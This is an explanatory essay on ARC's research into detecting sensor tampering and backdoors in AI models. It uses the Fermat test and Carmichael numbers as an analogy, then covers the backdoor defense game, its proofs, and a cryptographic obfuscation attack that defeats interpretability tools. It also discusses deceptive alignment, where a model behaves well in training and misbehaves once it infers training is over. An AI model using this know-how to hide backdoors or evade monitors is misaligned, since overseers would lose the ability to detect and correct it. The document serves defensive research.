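Christiano's best example is the Fermat primality test, a quick way to check whether a large number n is prime. You pick a random number a smaller than n, divide aⁿ by n, and see whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes. For example, 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. But 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

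Some composite numbers pass the test by chance. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3. Trying another value of a shows that most such numbers are composite, but this never works for a Carmichael number, which passes with every a. According to Taylor's *Primality Testing and the Miller-Rabin Algorithm*, a composite number n is a Carmichael number exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p.

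The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. To see why this is enough, take the factor 11. If 11 doesn't divide a, then a¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. So does a⁵⁶⁰, because 560 is a multiple of 10, and a⁵⁶¹ therefore leaves the same remainder as a. If 11 does divide a, both remainders are 0. Either way, 11 divides a⁵⁶¹ − a. The same argument works for 3 and 17, so 561 also divides a⁵⁶¹ − a and therefore passes.

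A prime also satisfies the rule about p − 1, because its only prime factor is n itself. We could therefore describe why both kinds of number pass in the same way, just as "the two maxima are equal" described both routes through the three-number circuit. But a prime passes because it has no smaller factors, while 561 passes because three separate divisibility conditions all happen to hold.

Carmichael numbers are rare, with only seven below 10,000 compared with 1,229 primes. They become a problem when someone searches for a number that passes the test and also meets another condition. For example, no prime above 3 is a multiple of 3, but a search for one that relies on the Fermat test will return 561. Christiano worries that a search for plans with good predicted camera footage could return tampering in the same way.

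One reader objected that an AI that can't recognise Carmichael numbers just lacks a skill, which more training could supply. Christiano replied that an AI without this skill could still be harmful, because it could keep generating plans until one passed the test, without being able to tell that the plan passed for the wrong reason.

### How a better test exposes 561

The Miller–Rabin test can distinguish 561 from a prime. Because 560 = 35 × 16, it can reach 2⁵⁶⁰ by computing 2³⁵ and squaring four times.

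| Power of 2 | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The step from 67 to 1 proves that 561 is composite. If the square of a number s leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime, the prime divides s² − 1 = (s − 1)(s + 1), so it must divide one of the two factors. For s = 67, the factors are 66 and 68. 561 divides their product, 4,488 = 8 × 561, but it divides neither factor. Its prime factors are split between them, since 3 and 11 divide 66 while 17 divides 68.

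The prime 17 follows the expected pattern. Dividing the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers of 3 by 17 leaves remainders of 3, 9, 13, 16 and 1, and the remainder just before the 1 is 16, which is 17 − 1.

A single value of a can still fail to reveal that a number is composite. With a = 101, for instance, the first remainder is 560 and all later remainders are 1, so 561 passes. But at most a quarter of the possible values fail for any given odd composite number, so the chance that ten random values all fail is less than one in a million.

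The Fermat test's intermediate steps can already show that 561 is not prime. One standard way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring goes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, and the last two leave remainders of 67 and 1 when divided by 561. A detector that treats each remainder as a separate activation would not flag 67. It would need to apply the rule that 561 cannot be prime if the remainder just before the first 1 is anything other than 560.

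### Finding the better test

The Fermat test doesn't show how to find the Miller–Rabin test. People used the Fermat test for many years before Gary Miller published the stronger one in 1976. An automatic method that turned one into the other without using any facts about numbers would have to rediscover the stronger test. Christiano thinks a network could likewise learn something like the Fermat test in training while the stronger test remained too hard to find.

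Another strong test, AKS, uses the fact that if n is prime, the middle coefficients in the expansion of (a + X)ⁿ are all multiples of n. For n = 3 they are 3 and 3, while for n = 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. The full expansion is too long for large n, so the test shortens it by treating Xʳ as 1 for some small r.

Christiano would be more optimistic if someone could describe a stronger test as a short list of changes to the Fermat test, such as which parts to randomise. Training might then find the stronger test about as quickly as it found the original. AKS looks like the better candidate for such a description, though a short description doesn't guarantee that training would find it.

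A commenter on the post pointed out that "we can distinguish the mechanisms" might mean only that a fast program for doing so exists, or also that we have a fast way to construct it from the model. For the Fermat test, the program exists, but nobody knows a general way to construct it. An operator who wants to check a new model's features needs a way to construct the program.

Christiano agreed that the distinction matters, and thinks no method could construct the program for every model, because someone could deliberately scramble a model's code. The weaker goal of a method that also receives a hint would be enough, as long as the hint is no harder to learn than the model was. Christiano reasons that if training can find a scrambled model, it should also be able to find the key to unscrambling it.

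### A 20% chance

ARC's main hope was that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

It would be strange for a hidden structure to affect what a circuit does without leaving any detectable sign, which is one reason for hope. Christiano also knew of no counterexample. The Fermat test came closest, but it isn't a counterexample because good primality tests exist.

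One reason to doubt the claim is that it covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for fields as different as number theory and neural networks, and such sweeping claims are usually false. The lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for the claim, because it is hard to search for one without an agreed definition of distinct mechanisms.

Some calculations also depend on a structure without making it explicit. Suppose two workers need one job each. Worker 1 can do both jobs, and worker 2 can do only job 1. We write an arbitrary number for each job a worker can do and zero for each job they can't:

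| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 0 |

The determinant is 3 × 0 − 5 × 2 = −10. Each product corresponds to one way of assigning the jobs, so a nonzero determinant proves that a valid assignment exists. With hundreds of workers, a computer can still calculate the determinant quickly, because although the result depends on the assignments, the calculation doesn't list them.

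If no efficient tool can distinguish tampering from success, better interpretability tools won't help. Developers would need to use some other fact about tampering. Christiano suggests making sensors so hard to fool that doing the task honestly is easier. Another option is to make sensors too hard to fool by accident, then look for signs that the AI is trying to fool them. Developers might also be able to show that an AI that understands its surroundings well enough can recognise its own tampering.

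### A game with a planted trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a related problem that is precise enough for proofs. An attacker plants a backdoor in a function, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, decides how to draw random inputs and picks an original function f from an agreed class, such as all circuits up to a certain size.
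2. A random draw determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function, f*, from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on other random inputs.

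The game is about a function's output, not its route. But suppose f is the detector people wanted and f* is the feature they have. If f* activates on the trigger and f doesn't, the trigger has caused a wrong-reason activation.

The defender can succeed only if the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could pick two functions that differ only on that input and present either one as the original.

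ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the defender receives a particular input instead of having to judge the whole function. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues had used digital signatures to plant a backdoor in a simple kind of model. No efficient procedure could distinguish that model from a clean one, even given the model's full description. Checking individual inputs may still work on such a model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of secrecy, in which even unlimited computing time and full access to the network would not reveal the backdoor.

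### A defender with unlimited time

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − c × d × ε)

Here c stays between two fixed positive constants, and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer on one number but can't output 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of weights. A defender checking a network with a million weights can therefore expect to do well only if ε is much smaller than one in a million.

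The defender wins by training new models to imitate the suspicious function, each on a separate random sample of the function's outputs. If most of the models disagree with the function on the suspicious input, the defender flags that input. The samples have to be small enough that most contain no input on which f and f* differ. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of containing such an input.

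In the three-number circuit, for example, 4,950 of the million inputs take the rare route, so a sample of 40 inputs has an 82% chance of containing none of them. A model trained on the circuit's outputs for such a sample might learn to check whether b is the largest number. It would then predict 0 for (60, 12, 60), where the circuit outputs 1.

This defence does not involve examining routes. It depends on activations for the wrong reason being rare and on the intended rule being easy to learn from the other answers. It would probably fail on the horse classifier, because the watermark was common enough for the new models to learn it too.

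### A defence that reads the route

The general version of this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees, they found a faster defence that does look at the route.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, in which each answer determines the next question. The path ends at a leaf, which gives the output. If the input is a string of random bits, the chance of reaching a particular leaf after 20 questions is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore needs 20 or more questions for at most 0.1% of inputs.

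Suppose two such trees, f and f*, disagree on the trigger. Then they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. If the paths to those leaves have lengths k and k*, these inputs make up at least 1 in 2^(k + k*) of all inputs. This share can't exceed ε, so if ε is 1 in 2⁴⁰, k + k* must be at least 40. The path in f is almost certainly shorter than 20 questions, because the trigger was a random input when the attacker chose f, so the path in f* must be longer than 20. The defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if the path is long.

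Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, but it is difficult to extend even to simple logical formulas. For example, a light should come on when switches 20 and 21 are both on, but an attacker also wants it to come on when switches 1 to 20 are on and switch 21 is off. The obvious way to do this is to add a part that checks whether the first 20 switches are all on. This happens in about one random setting in a million, so the part would be conspicuous when active.

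Thomas Read found an equivalent formula that is much harder to detect. Every logic gate in it receives each possible combination of inputs on at least an eighth of random settings. So a detector that looks for unusual inputs at individual gates would find nothing, though it might succeed if it first rewrote the formula in the obvious form.

### Hiding a special case with cryptography

Christiano and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing for circuits made of logic gates. ARC considers these circuits essentially as expressive as neural networks.

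The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient procedure can determine which of them a rewritten version came from. Cryptographers have shown how to construct this kind of obfuscation under well-studied assumptions.

The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and uses an obfuscated version of it as f. After learning the trigger, the attacker builds f* as follows:

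1. Replace the key with a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger, and write the correct answer for the trigger directly into the program. The program still behaves exactly like f, so no efficient procedure can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
2. Change the answer for the trigger to the wrong one, then obfuscate the program. The punctured key doesn't help anyone work out the correct answer, so the defender can't efficiently tell that this one is wrong.

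The resulting program treats one input as a special case, so that input takes a very different route from the others. Yet no efficient inspection of the finished program can reveal this. Clustering, attribution, circuit tracing and patching would all fail, because they are efficient procedures that start from the finished network.

### Watching the network form

Anyone with the original key could defeat this attack by computing the correct answer for the trigger and comparing it with the program's answer. ARC sees a parallel with neural networks, whose developers can observe the training data and the whole training process as well as the finished weights. This extra information might reveal what developers couldn't find from the weights alone.

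This idea is central to Michael Winer's overview of research at the Alignment Research Center. Researchers would track new structure as training adds it to the weights, then use it to estimate how the finished network behaves. Winer writes that ARC considers this monitoring necessary for building probes that an adversary can't fool.

So far this is only a plan. ARC has no good general way to describe the structure it hopes to find, and Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. In the cryptographic attack, the missing information is a short key. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a training run that makes many small changes to billions of weights. Someone who downloads a finished network may also have no record of its training.

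### What the proofs imply for ordinary networks

The negative result rules out an efficient method that works on every possible network, but it doesn't establish how often methods will fail on ordinarily trained networks. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. A looser kind of obfuscation is more plausible, since researchers still understand little of how most trained networks work.

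The positive results are also hard to apply to ARC's main concern, a model that behaves well in training and badly later, when it sees signs that training is over. The proofs assume a random trigger, but the model's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves. Training new models to imitate this one might also reproduce the problem, because similar training caused it. Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to transfer better if they can detect the reasoning that leads a model to conclude it is in training, but few examples of such defences are available to them.

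Nobody appears to have proved or refuted Christiano's broader claim since then. The 2024 paper leaves open the narrower, precisely stated question of whether a defender can efficiently protect circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits from examples. Defending them would therefore require something other than training imitators, and might require examining the route itself.
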